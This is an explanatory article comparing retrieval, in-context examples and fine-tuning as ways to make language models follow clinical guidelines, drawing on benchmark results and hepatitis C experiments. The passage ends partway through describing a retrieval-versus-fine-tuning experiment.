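# Retrieval, In-Context Examples or Fine-Tuning: How to Make Language Models Follow Clinical Guidelines

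## Clinical guidelines and three ways to adapt a model to them

A clinical guideline is a document in which an expert body, such as a national institute, medical society or hospital, recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on data that includes many guidelines, but a general model does not reliably give the advice that the applicable guideline prescribes for a particular patient. Developers can try to correct this in three ways. They can supply guideline text along with the question, supply solved cases for the model to imitate, or train the model further. These options differ in cost and in how quickly developers can update the model's advice when a guideline is revised, and the best option for a given task is not obvious in advance.

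### What a guideline contains

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of benefits and harms. For a model, the unit that matters is the recommendation, a single rule that pairs a set of conditions with an action. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each one, they recorded the clinical context, the recommended action and its goal, the strength of the recommendation, and the level of evidence behind it.

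Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, write a recommendation as a function:

Y = f(X)

Here X is a list of facts about the patient, Y is the prescribed action, and f is a small decision tree. Each branching point is a yes-or-no test such as "age ≥ 65" or "eGFR < 30". (The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, is the usual measure of kidney function; lower is worse.) Exceptions add branches, for example for patients who are pregnant or already take an interacting drug. To follow the rule, a model has to get every test along the branch right, and a patient who misses one condition by a single unit may need a different treatment.

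Guideline panels also grade their own advice. GRADE, a widely used method, rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence for it. These grades matter because the evidence is often thin. In a set of practice bulletins for American obstetricians that the Institute of Medicine cites, good and consistent evidence supported 29% of the recommendations. When a panel makes a weak recommendation, it expects reasonable doctors and patients to differ. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* raises the concern that models turn such cautious wording into definitive advice. A model that answers "give drug B" where the panel wrote "consider drug B" names the right drug but overstates the strength of the recommendation.

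### Why guidelines are hard for a model

Clinical guidelines change over time. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations in 26 guidelines from NICE, the British guideline body. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it. Recommendations about drugs lasted 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments. COVID-19 was an unusually fast-moving field, and an earlier analysis of ordinary NICE guidelines found a median life of 60 months. Even at that slower pace, part of what a model learned will be out of date after a few years in service.

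There is direct evidence that old medical knowledge stays in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine its output. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on questions drawn from medical systematic reviews, including 512 whose answers had changed over time, and found that all eight gave some outdated answers. Models are also unreliable when asked for a specific older version of a guideline. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models answered questions about a guideline as it stood in a named earlier year, and their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current version. A hospital that has not yet adopted the newest edition therefore cannot rely on naming the year in the prompt to get answers that match the edition it uses.

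Guidelines also differ from place to place. Shen and colleagues restricted their training material to American sources for this reason, while the collection of Tan and colleagues spans nine countries and regions. Even within one country, there may be more than one guideline for the same condition, and the Institute of Medicine complained in 2011 that recommendations from multiple organizations often conflicted. A model trained on all of these guidelines cannot determine which one applies to the doctor who is asking unless the prompt contains that information.

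The last difficulty is page layout. Many rules sit in dosing tables and flowcharts, where the condition is a column heading, the action is a cell and the exception is a footnote. Software that converts the page to plain text can separate a number from the drug it applies to. Test builders often avoid this problem. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, built cases from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines but left out those that consist mainly of flowcharts or diagrams. That is reasonable for a text benchmark, but it means the scores measure performance on the more readable guidelines.

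### Four things a test can measure

A hypothetical guideline recommends drug B instead of drug A when kidney function (eGFR) is below 30. Researchers can test a model by asking it to recall the rule ("Below what eGFR does drug B replace drug A?"). They can ask a question about the rule, often multiple-choice and with the decisive condition already pointed out ("Which drug does the guideline recommend in severe kidney disease?"). They can describe a patient, such as a 71-year-old woman whose eGFR of 24 is listed among twenty other laboratory values, and ask what to prescribe. Or they can ask for a diagnosis, such as the disease that damaged her kidneys, which a model can name correctly without using the rule.

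Only the test with the patient measures adherence in the full sense, which means giving the advice the guideline prescribes for that patient. The prompt contains no hint that kidney function matters in this case or that a rule about it exists.

A model can recall a guideline correctly and still fail to apply it to a patient. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and trained commercial models on a sample of the updated answers. One change raised the age for routine vaccination of healthy adults against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75. After training, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly gave 75 as the threshold, but it recommended the vaccine for a healthy woman of 72 and cited the threshold of 60. Testing only whether the model could state the threshold would have missed this failure. Over the whole medical set, GPT-4o reproduced 72% of the answers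 it had trained on and handled 30% of the matching patient cases correctly. The figures for the smaller GPT-4o mini were 96% and 54%. These models are from 2024, and current ones may do better.

Following a guideline's steps more closely also does not always lead to more correct decisions. Chen and colleagues gave 16 models the full guideline and a case, then scored both the final decision and the steps taken to reach it. They compared the model's steps with the guideline's in order and averaged the mismatch, so 0% would be a perfect match. GPT-5.4 followed the steps most closely, with a mismatch of 28%, but reached the right decision in only 63% of cases. Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, got the most decisions right, 76%, with a mismatch of 41%. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to ask for the patient's facts one question at a time, from 75% to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from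 63% to 24% for GPT-5.4. Most tests of guideline methods give the model a complete written case, so they don't measure how well it gathers those facts.

These distinctions affect how far one can trust summaries of the field. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and accepted diagnostic accuracy, triage accuracy, rates of invented content and several other outcomes as measures of success. A method that does well across these measures may not be the one that makes a model follow a guideline.

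### What each method changes

A language model with weights φ takes a text x and assigns a probability P_φ(y | x) to each possible continuation y. This probability depends on both the text and the weights. Retrieval and in-context examples change the text, while fine-tuning changes the weights.

The baseline is the same model with no guideline text, examples or further training. The prompt contains only a description of the 71-year-old patient with an eGFR of 24 and the question of what to prescribe. If drug A is the usual treatment for her condition, most of the training text about the condition will link it to drug A, so the model will probably recommend drug A, which is wrong for her.

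Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt. The model now receives the sentence "if kidney function is below 30, give drug B, not drug A", followed by the same patient's description. It still has to find the 24 in her results, compare it with 30 and name drug B. Whole-guideline prompting puts the full document in the prompt without a search, so the same sentence appears among hundreds of others.

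That surrounding text makes models less accurate. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) tested models on questions that require them to apply written rules, and accuracy fell when the number of rules in the prompt rose from 100 to 1,000. With only the right rules in the prompt, the three models tested were 74% to 90% accurate. A good search therefore helps, but even a perfect one leaves some answers wrong, because models also have to apply the rules correctly.

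In-context examples, also known as few-shot prompting, are solved questions placed in the prompt for the model to imitate, without changing its weights. For the kidney rule, the prompt might contain one patient with an eGFR of 22 and the answer "drug B", another with an eGFR of 61 and the answer "drug A", and then the new patient, whose eGFR is 24. Since 24 is close to 22, drug B is the natural answer. But the prompt doesn't state the rule, and any cut-off between 22 and 61 fits both examples, so they don't determine which drug a patient with an eGFR of 38 should get. Adding the reasoning to the solved case ("22 is below 30, so drug B") helps a great deal, but the example is then also a way of giving the model guideline text. Dynamic example selection, which picks the most similar stored cases for each new patient, also reduces the ambiguity, provided that the stored cases don't come from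 the same source as the test questions, since that could leak the answers.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. The material can be guideline text, question-answer pairs or answers that earn a reward. In the supervised form, each training item is a prompt x with a target answer y, and training adjusts φ to minimise the negative log-probability of the target given the prompt:

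L(φ) = − Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P_φ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over the pieces of the answer, each predicted from the prompt and the pieces before it. If the model gives "drug B" a probability of 0.2 for our patient, that item contributes −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.11. After training on many such patients, the model should still answer drug B when given the baseline prompt, which has no rule and no examples.

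Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual economy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W fixed and add a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training B and A instead of W reduces the number of trained weights from d × k to r × (d + k) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the baseline model. In practice, a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA.

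*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a width of 4,096 for Meta's smallest model in that release. One square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. For the much larger GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hospital could therefore keep a separate correction for every edition of a guideline using little storage.

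Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model writes its own answers instead of learning to copy a target text, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Shen and colleagues apply it after supervised training. They score an answer 1 if it matches the guideline's output, 0 if it does not, and −1 if it breaks the required format.

### When the threshold moves to 45

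Suppose the expert body revises the rule so that drug B replaces drug A below an eGFR of 45 instead of 30. The 71-year-old with an eGFR of 24 still gets drug B, but the correct treatment for a patient with an eGFR of 38 changes from drug A to drug B.

| Method | Prompt | Weights | What the revision requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Patient only | Original | A newer model |
| Retrieval | Passage, then patient | Original | A new passage in the collection |
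| In-context examples | Solved cases, then patient | Original | New answers for stored cases from 30 to 44 |
| Fine-tuning | Patient only | Changed | New training answers and a new training run |
| Combined system (fine-tuned model with retrieval) | Passage, then patient | Changed | A new passage, and probably a new training run |

When a guideline changes, a retrieval system can be updated in minutes. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five researcher-written hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines prescribe different treatment. The test took place within days of the new guideline's release, so the model could hardly have learned it in training. Seven physicians rated the answers. Although five cases are very few, agreement with the 2024 guideline was 51% without its text and 91%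 when GPT-4 was given the text.

The repair works less well if the old passage stays in the collection, because a search may then return both 30 and 45. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They collected 1,709 revisions to recommendations, including 116 threshold changes, and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but it fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did so in 58.5%. Explicitly instructing it to put the new evidence first raised this only to 59.3%, although outdated content became rarer.

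Much of the shortfall consists of dropped qualifiers and partial updates. An incomplete answer can still be safe, but in a sample of 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, two clinicians found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong. A limitation is that GPT-5 both extracted the revisions and graded the answers. The clinicians were somewhat stricter than GPT-5 on the sample, so its grading probably did not exaggerate the problem.

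In-context examples fail in a way that is harder to notice. The two solved cases, an eGFR of 22 with drug B and an eGFR of 61 with drug A, are correct under both the old rule and the new one, so nothing in the prompt indicates that a patient with an eGFR of 38 should now get drug B. A larger store of cases makes the problem worse at first, because a stored case with an eGFR of 38 and the answer "drug A" is now wrong, and dynamic selection would choose that case for the new patient.

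Fine-tuning needs the most work. If the training patients have eGFR values spread evenly from 15 to 89, the revision flips the answers for those from 30 to 44, which is 15 of the 75 values. Someone has to find and correct that fifth of the training set before retraining. LoRA makes retraining easier, because the developer can discard the old correction BA and train a new one on the original weights. But those weights may favour a threshold of 30, learned from older guidelines in the original training data. The RSV case is a real example of this problem, because GPT-4o learned to recite the new threshold but still applied the old one to the patient.

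In a system that combines fine-tuning with retrieval, the two sources can conflict, for example when the model was fine-tuned on a value of 30 and the retrieved passage gives 45. *Facts Fade Fast* cites earlier research in which models answered from what they had memorised instead of from the current retrieved text. Retrieving the current passage therefore does not guarantee a current answer if the model was trained heavily on the previous version.

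### What each method should be good at

The mechanics suggest some expectations. They are hypotheses, and experiments on real guidelines can overturn them.

Retrieval and whole-guideline prompting should work best where the guideline states an explicit rule that changes often. They should work worst where the search misses the relevant passage or the model is too weak to apply the text it receives. General research on learning supports the first claim. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked it to draw inferences from them. In one dataset, the facts gave fictional celebrities' names before their descriptions, and the model had to name each celebrity from the description. Its accuracy was nearly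 perfect with the facts in the prompt and close to zero after plain fine-tuning.

The gap was smaller when the facts were part of a larger coherent structure. It closed, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers gave a model the same facts in its prompt and added the inferences it drew to the training data. For the kidney rule, this implies that a single question and answer about the threshold is poor training material, while hundreds of examples with varied patients on both sides of the threshold might work well.

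In-context examples should help most with things that are easier to show than to state, such as the format of an answer, the level of detail a clinic expects, or which of twenty laboratory values determines the answer. They should help little with a rule that none of the examples covers. They should also matter less as models improve, because a stronger model needs fewer hints about what the task is.

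Fine-tuning should help on narrow, stable tasks with plenty of labelled cases, and with small models that follow long prompts badly. The content of the training data should matter as much as the amount. *MedGUIDE* (2025) reports training models directly on 55 decision trees from American cancer guidelines, then testing them on patient questions without the trees in the prompt. Most models improved only marginally, but Meditron-7B, an older medical model, nearly doubled its low initial score.

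Fine-tuning can work better than retrieval, though, even for guidelines that change. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) updated Qwen3-4B with current cancer guidelines and tested it on 1,992 cases of cancer staging, or classifying how far a tumour has spread. The unmodified model scored 57.6%. Two retrieval methods raised the score to 59.6% and 60.0%, while fine-tuning raised it to between 61.5% and 64.8%, depending on the format of the training questions. The best format grouped several similar patients around one shared list of answers, so that the model had to learn what separates them. Retrieval also lowered the model's score on a general test of conversations with clinicians from 0.247 to below 0.2, while fine-tuning in the best format raised it slightly.

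This result warrants caution because staging is a classification task, which should suit fine-tuning, and the training questions targeted recommendations that the base model had rejected. A model with only four billion weights also makes poor use of retrieved text. But fine-tuning did perform best, even though the guidelines had changed. The experiment also shows that tests become outdated, as models do. The updated model's score on the lung-cancer questions in *MedGUIDE* fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, which the researchers attribute to an answer key that follows superseded guidelines.

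A combined system should outperform either method alone when the two make different mistakes, for instance when training teaches the model to check kidney function and the retrieved passage provides the current number. Combining them should help little when a strong model already applies the passage correctly, and it may hurt performance when the weights are out of date. The review by Patel and colleagues found that combined systems generally performed best in complex clinical workflows, but it rated 25 of its 35 studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, so that ranking is a weak basis for choosing a method.

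## Knowing a guideline and applying it: a test in conversations

The RSV vaccine case showed that a model can state a guideline's rule and still not apply it to a patient. Putting the guideline text in the prompt may not fix this, so the choice of method depends partly on how often it happens. In March 2026, Tan and colleagues released a benchmark that uses conversations between patients and doctors to compare models' ability to recognise a recommendation with their ability to act on it.

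### From guideline to conversation

The researchers collected 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies, hospitals and guideline platforms. GPT-4o screened out weaker documents such as consensus statements and position papers, which left 4,792. Of these, the researchers kept the 3,418 published between 2015 and August 2025. Canada, Britain and Germany supply 63% of the recommendations and the United States 13%. The collection covers all 24 specialties that the American Board of Medical Specialties defines.

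DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, then wrote one conversation for each of the 32,155 recommendations, marking the point where the doctor applies it. Each conversation is used in two tests. In the detection test, the model being tested reads the whole conversation with the marker removed and lists the guideline recommendations it contains and the guideline each comes from. In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model writes the doctor's next reply. The prompt contains no guideline text or instructions, so this measures the baseline. GPT-4o compares each output with the original recommendation and scores it 1 or 0.

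The scoring instructions include a worked example about a patient called Jamie. The recommendation is to screen adults with Down syndrome for type 2 diabetes every three years from the age of 30, even without symptoms, using fasting glucose or HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar). The reply being scored describes this to Jamie as a routine check, mentions last year's slightly raised cholesterol, and proposes blood tests, a physical exam and "a regular screening and vaccination plan".

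This reply scores 0 because it never mentions diabetes, the specific test or the three-year interval, although nothing in it is wrong and the blood tests might include glucose. In the detection test, the doctor's advice about diabetes screening would already be in the text, and the model would only have to identify it.

### Detection and adherence by model

Tan and colleagues tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025.

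| Model | Detected the recommendation | Named the guideline | Adhered to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

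Every model detected more recommendations than it followed, but a model's detection rate does not reliably predict its adherence rate. GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B have almost the same detection rate, yet GPT-5 adhered nearly three times as often. Baichuan-M2 came last on detection and third on adherence. The rank correlation between the two rates is only about 0.36, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both.

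Detection varied little between specialties. Adherence varied more and was highest in preventive medicine, where every model exceeded 32%. In radiology and thoracic surgery, no model reached 55%.

The researchers also separately analyzed 6,632 recommendations where an omission or delay could cause severe harm or death within hours to days. On these, detection rose and adherence fell for all eight models. GPT-5's adherence fell by two points to 61.3%, and Llama 3 8B's by five points to 16.7%. This may be because urgent recommendations tend to name a specific action, which is easy to spot in a transcript, but general advice doesn't match it.

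### Is detection an upper bound?

Tan and colleagues suggest that detection rates may serve as an upper bound on adherence, because a model has to possess a rule before it can apply it. On average, detection was higher than adherence for every model in every specialty, which fits this idea. But the detection test doesn't establish that a model possesses the rule. A model that has never seen the guideline could still pick out "HbA1c every three years" as a recommendation, because the doctor in the transcript has just said it.

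A model can also follow a guideline it doesn't know. The researchers inspected 20 cases involving guidelines published after GPT-4o's release to see how it could follow advice it had not been trained on. Some of the recommendations repeated earlier editions or older literature. Others, such as encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help, required little more than tact.

The gap between the two rates, which ranges from 16 points for GPT-5 to 58 for Llama 3 8B, therefore includes both cases where the model never learned the rule and cases where it did not apply a rule it had learned. Separating them would require asking each model to state the rule without giving it a transcript that contains the rule.

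### How reliable the scores are

To check GPT-4o's scoring of adherence, clinicians and postgraduate medical students rated 600 replies as 0, 0.5 or 1. Where they gave a clear 0 or 1, GPT-4o agreed with them well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). That figure excludes the 44% of replies that the raters considered half right. GPT-4o, which could only pass or fail a reply, failed some of these (25% of the sample) and passed the rest (19%). Counting all partial answers as successes would raise the adherence rate in this sample by about 25 points, and counting them all as failures would lower it by about 19. Both shifts are larger than GPT-5's 13-point lead over DeepSeek-R1.

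Some replies pass too easily. One guideline recommends tebentafusp, a specific immunotherapy for a cancer of the eye. GPT-4o replied only that newer treatments "like immunotherapy" might be an option, and GPT-4o, as judge, counted this as adherence. The test can also be too harsh, because it scores a single reply. A model that sensibly asks another question before giving advice gets 0 unless the same reply also covers the recommendation.

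Two of the tested models also helped to run the test. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest detection rate, wrote the conversations, and GPT-4o judged all the models' replies, including its own. Clinicians reviewed 1,500 of the conversations and found that nearly all contained the intended recommendation and led up to it plausibly, but about 55% had minor clinical flaws, such as a doctor who didn't explain the risks of a treatment. The large differences between models are probably real despite these problems, but the models' percentages don't show how often real patients would receive the recommended care.

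### Real hospital patients in 2024

An earlier study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), used the real records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). In one version, the model received all the relevant findings at once. In the other, it started with only the history of the illness and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan.

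Privacy rules barred the researchers from sending the records to outside companies, so they could not test GPT-4. They used five models built on Meta's Llama 2, two of them adapted to medicine. These models could handle only about 2,400 words at a time and had to summarise longer records.

Four physicians diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full information. The three German residents averaged 87.5% and the senior American physician scored 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points less than the doctors. On the whole dataset, the three general models scored between 59% and 68% with full information, and between 46% and 55% when they had to gather it themselves.

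Hager and colleagues scored the models against clinical guidelines but did not give the models those guidelines. All the guidelines call for a physical examination, which Llama 2 Chat requested for 98% of patients but WizardLM for only 64%. No model consistently ordered every necessary type of laboratory test. The researchers scored treatment advice only for patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly and who had received the treatment. Llama 2 Chat recommended removing the appendix in 97.5% of the appendicitis cases scored, but the models rarely recommended bowel surgery for patients with a perforated colon.

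The models also often failed to classify laboratory results as low, normal or high, even when given the normal range. OASST, the best of the three, was correct on 70% of low results and 77% of high results, while WizardLM was correct on 46% and 24%. A model this weak could misapply the kidney rule even with the guideline in its prompt, because it can't reliably recognize that 24 is below 30.

Later reviews do not always report this study accurately. Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, cite it to support the claim that medically adapted models are more reliable than general ones. Hager and colleagues found no significant overall advantage for either medical model, and neither could complete the information-gathering task. One of them, Meditron, had clinical guidelines in its training data. The study is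 also not evidence that models ignore guidelines they are given, because none of the models was given one.

### What newer models have changed

The diagnostic scores from 2024 are out of date. On the same dataset, *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) reports 59% to 85% for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, depending on how several copies of the model work together. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a broader test of the same kind, with 19 classes of diagnosis. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.7% with full information and 87.9% when it gathered the information itself, a loss of 0.8 points compared with 11 to 13 for the Llama 2 models. The loss is still large for very small models such as Qwen 3.5 2B, which fell from 82.0% to 51.3%.

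Some high scores partly reflect an easier task. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), GPT-4o scored between 88% and 99% on the same four abdominal diseases, but the prompt listed the four possible answers. Doctors also no longer always outscore models. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which mainly evaluates a diagnostic product called Doctorina, physicians gave the reference diagnosis in 57% of 150 primary-care cases, and four general models did so in 67% to 79%.

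These results all concern diagnosis, and progress on adherence is harder to document. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5's adherence rate was 21 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, although its detection rate was 3 points lower. That suggests newer models have become better at using guidelines in conversation, but not at recognising them. The benchmark includes no model released after August 2025, so current adherence rates may well be higher.

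### What guideline text can and cannot repair

Researchers can measure how much of the problem is missing knowledge by putting the guideline in the prompt and counting the errors that remain. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models this way. The models made the right decision in only 58% to 76% of written cases, although the prompt held all the information they needed. *MedGUIDE* made the task easier by supplying only the relevant decision tree, but Meditron-70B's accuracy still rose only from 23% to 46% (weighted for the number of answer options).

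In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the patient's facts into a fixed form, ordinary computer code to follow the guideline's branches, and the language model again to write up the result. They compared this with methods in which the model had the same guideline knowledge but made the decision itself. On Chen and colleagues' cases, Qwen3-8B agreed with the guideline's conclusion 83% of the time when it decided alone and 96% when code applied the rules. Five other, more elaborate methods, in which the model searched the guideline, reviewed its own work or consulted other copies of itself, scored between 73% and 84%.

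Some of that 13-point gain may come from the different way the system organises the patient's facts, rather than from applying the rules correctly. The test also suits the system, because Chen and colleagues generated their cases from decision trees. On the *MedGUIDE* questions, where several options can remain open after the code has run, the gain over the model alone was less than one point. Code also can't correct facts that the model has misread. On determining the exact stage of a lung cancer from English-language records, the system raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 3% to only 32%. Lu and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, and a stronger model would probably have less to gain.

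More medical training does not reliably help either. Baichuan-M3, a version of Qwen3-235B with further training in clinical decision-making, made the right decision 67% of the time on Chen and colleagues' written cases, compared with 76% for the original model. Training can focus more directly on applying rules, as Shen and colleagues do with programs derived from guidelines.

A developer can therefore check whether missing knowledge is the main problem before building anything, by placing the correct passage in the prompt by hand for a sample of patient cases. If the model now gives the right advice, it was, and a search that reliably finds the passage should fix most of the errors. If the model still gets the cases wrong, better retrieval won't be enough, and the developer has reason to try worked examples, training on patient cases, a stronger model, or code that applies the rule.

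## Hepatitis C: one guideline used as text, as examples and as training data

Two linked experiments on hepatitis C tested how much guideline text can improve a model's answers, and how it compares with worked examples and fine-tuning. *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) put a guideline in the prompt as text and then added solved questions as examples. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* (Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval from the same guideline with fine-tuning on it. Both experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores.

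Hepatitis C is a viral infection of the liver. Drugs called direct-acting antivirals clear it in more than 90% of patients, but the right combination depends on the genotype (strain) of the virus, the amount of liver scarring, kidney function, earlier treatment and the patient's other medicines. The 2020 guideline from the European Association for the Study of the Liver lists the drugs' interactions with other medicines in tables.

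This guideline is also unusually stable. Its title includes the phrase "final update of the series", so the need to retrain after each revision should count less against fine-tuning here than elsewhere. The guideline was published well before GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, so the model may already have been trained on it.

### The whole guideline in the prompt

Two hepatologists on Kresevic's team wrote 20 questions. Ten drew on the guideline's main text, five drew on its tables, and five described a patient. GPT-4 Turbo answered each question five times in each of six settings, which gave 100 answers per setting. The same hepatologists marked every answer as completely accurate or not, without knowing which setting had produced it. They disagreed on 5% of the answers and settled those by discussion.

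Each setting built on the previous one. The baseline prompt contained only the question. The second setting added the guideline as raw text, extracted from the PDF by software. For the third, the researchers removed page headers and the bibliography by hand and supplied the tables as comma-separated files. For the fourth, they gave the whole document a consistent structure and rewrote the tables as lists. The fifth added instructions on how to read that structure, and the sixth added 54 solved questions.

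| Prompt | All answers | Main-text questions | Table questions | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| Raw guideline text | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Cleaned text, tables as comma-separated files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Structured text, tables as lists | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| The same, with instructions | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| The same, with 54 examples | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

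Kresevic and colleagues call their method retrieval-augmented generation, but they state that they did not divide the guideline into chunks. They gave the model the full document with every question, so this was whole-guideline prompting. GPT-4 Turbo could read about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which was enough for a document of this length. The 99% score is therefore evidence of how well the model used a guideline included in its prompt, not of how well a search finds the right paragraph.

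With the raw text in the prompt, the model still gave 33 wrong answers out of 100. The later settings removed all but one of those errors while adding almost no medical information, so many of these errors came from difficulty reading the guideline rather than an inability to apply it. A developer who pastes in a PDF and sees a score of 67% would be concluding too early that guideline text doesn't work.

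A score of 99% is still far above the 58% to 76% that Chen and colleagues found with full guidelines in the prompt. Giuffrè and colleagues, who share several members with the first team, suggest this is because each of the 20 questions concerned a specific part of the text and needed little interpretation. They also cite the first study's lack of leading hepatitis C experts to write the questions or grade the answers.

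Some of the patient cases were also easy. One describes a woman who takes amiodarone, a heart drug, and forgot to mention it when her doctor prescribed an antiviral. The question is whether she should tell the doctor before starting treatment. That wording gives away the decisive fact and nearly the answer. A test of whether a model follows the guideline would list amiodarone among her medicines and ask what to prescribe.

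### Turning tables into lists

Reformatting helped most on the five table questions. Raw text raised accuracy from 28% to 44%, but this gain of four answers out of 25 could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Accuracy reached 60% with comma-separated tables and 96% with lists.

Before the main experiment, the researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could read the tables as images. It extracted the relevant information correctly only 16% of the time overall, with 48% accuracy on text-only tables and 0% on graphical tables.

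Lists probably help because one line can name both drugs and give the advice about combining them. In a comma-separated file, the model has to match a cell with a column heading that may be many lines above. When the researchers converted the tables to lists, they also labelled each section's title, recommendations and supporting text, and moved the tables into the main text, so this step did not test the effect of lists alone. But accuracy rose by 36 points on the table questions and stayed at 90% on the main-text questions, which suggests that the new table format caused most of the improvement.

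The instructions then led to nine more correct answers, five on the main text and four on the patient cases. They did not improve the score on the table questions, where the one remaining error was.

The 25 table answers are five answers to each of only five questions, so the jump from 60% to 96% could come from just two questions that the model went from usually missing to usually getting right. Kresevic and colleagues also compared each setting only with the baseline, not with the previous setting, so their tests show that the reformatted guideline beats no guideline but not which part of the reformatting was necessary.

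The team cleaned the text and converted the tables into lists by hand. A hospital would have to repeat this work for each new edition and check that every drug is still listed with the right advice, so it would take time to get revisions into the prompt. A mistake at this stage would give the model a wrong rule for every patient the rule covers.

### Why the 54 examples added nothing

GPT-4 Turbo was already getting 99 answers out of 100 right before the researchers added the solved questions, so the examples could have raised its score by one point at most. The result therefore doesn't show whether examples are useless or would greatly help a model that makes more mistakes.

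Adding the same 54 examples to the baseline prompt, where the model was wrong 57 times, and to the raw guideline, where it was wrong 33 times, could have shown whether examples make up for a missing or badly formatted guideline. Kresevic and colleagues conclude only that, with appropriate reformatting, examples "may not increase overall accuracy". Giuffrè gives broader advice in a doctoral thesis built on these experiments, *Validation of Guideline-Aligned Large Language Models for Safe Clinical Decision Making*, telling developers not to expect examples to replace careful retrieval and formatting. That may be true, but the experiment never tested examples as a replacement for either.

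### Retrieval against fine-tuning: the set-up

For the second experiment, two hepatologists wrote 15 new questions on when to treat, when to determine the genotype, drug interactions and kidney disease. They phrased the questions from a general, a patient's and a doctor's point of view, and a member of the panel that wrote the guideline approved them. In one question, which closely resembles the kidney rule used as an example earlier, a doctor has a patient with an eGFR below 30 and asks which of two antiviral combinations to use. As in the first experiment, the question points out the value that decides the answer.

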